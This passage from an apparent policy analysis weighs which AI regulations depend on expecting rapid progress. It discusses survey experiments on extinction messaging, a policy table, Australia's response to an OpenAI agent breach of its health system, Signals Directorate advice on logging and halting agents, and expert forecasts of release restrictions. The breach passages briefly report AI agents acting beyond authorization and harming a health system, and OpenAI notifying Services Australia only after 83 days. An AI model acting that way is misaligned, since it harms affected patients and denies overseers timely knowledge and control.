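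Only one result suggests that reading about extinction distracted people from immediate harms. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, but the difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the number of tests. It disappeared in the larger Study 3. The headlines did make people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale, but people in every group of Study 3 still considered immediate harms more likely.

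*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the experiments, goes too far in treating the claim of distraction as simply false. Participants rated each danger separately, so they could rate all of them highly, as voters could in the exit poll about data centers. But a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings has to divide those days among the dangers. The experiments are good evidence that people can hold both worries at once, but they don't show how legislators divide their time or how funders divide their money.

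Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilize people for long, while concern grows when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, don't see themselves in the story, and underestimate exponential growth. Underestimating exponential growth may make the assumption of rapid progress hard for campaigners to communicate. At the faster of METR's two long-run rates, the length of the tasks AI can finish would grow almost 50-fold in two years, which few people would guess. Jacob Coxon's warning stirred Congress in September 2026, but only after a summer of incidents involving existing agents.

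### Which policies presuppose rapid progress

One way to sort policies is to ask whether each would be worth adopting even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. If not, the next question is how likely rapid progress would have to be to justify it.

| How much the case relies on rapid progress | Policies | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly at all | Limits on police use of facial recognition, deadlines for reporting incidents, monitoring of agents, liability for harm | Existing systems can already do the harm |
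| On a modest chance of it | Federal testing of new models, regular audits, pension plans that allow for shrinking wages | The measures cost little compared with what could go wrong, and officials need time to prepare them |
| On its being likely | An immediate pause in training, a ban on recursive self-improvement, lighter rules in order to stay ahead of China | The costs or dangers begin at once, and slow progress would make the benefits much smaller |
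| On a different question | A permanent ban on superintelligence | The case depends on whether people could ever build it and control it |

Australia's response to the Medicare breach belongs mostly in the top row. On November 10 the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the government plans a dedicated regulator and significant penalties. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the new laws could start in 2027 and may bring stricter oversight of data centers. A reporting deadline might have cut most of the 83 days OpenAI took to notify Services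 Australia.

Some of the simplest precautions don't require a law. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published advice on AI agents on July 24, five weeks after the breach but before OpenAI had told the government about it. ASD (2026) recommended limits on what agents can plan and do on their own, logs of their actions, alerts for unauthorized behavior, and a way to halt the agents. The advice would be useful for the agents of 2026 and for much better ones.

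The formula for catastrophic risk gives a rough idea of how much more someone who expects rapid progress should be willing to pay to reduce that risk. Suppose a testing program would remove a tenth of the risk however fast AI progresses. It would lower the risk by 0.2 percentage points for someone who rules out rapid progress, 0.4 for someone who gives it a 25% chance, and 1 for someone who is certain of it. The person who is certain could justify paying five times as much as the person who rules it out, but both might approve of a cheap program.

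If progress is slow, a government can put off an expensive measure until it knows more. People who consider rapid progress unlikely therefore have a strong argument against an immediate pause, but a weaker one against training inspectors or writing reporting rules, because a government that needs these urgently can't produce them quickly.

The expert panel expects governments to go beyond easily adopted measures fairly soon. In Wave 9, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The American directive against two Anthropic models came on June 12, two days after the survey closed, but it wouldn't count as such a restriction because the models had already been released. Panelists who expected an early restriction pointed to powers under the EU's AI Act that were due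 to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought companies would hold back dangerous models themselves.

Such a restriction could easily come without rapid progress. Suppose there is a 25% chance of rapid progress by 2030, and that rapid progress would make a restriction certain. For the overall chance of a restriction to reach 50%, the chance under slower progress would have to be one in three.
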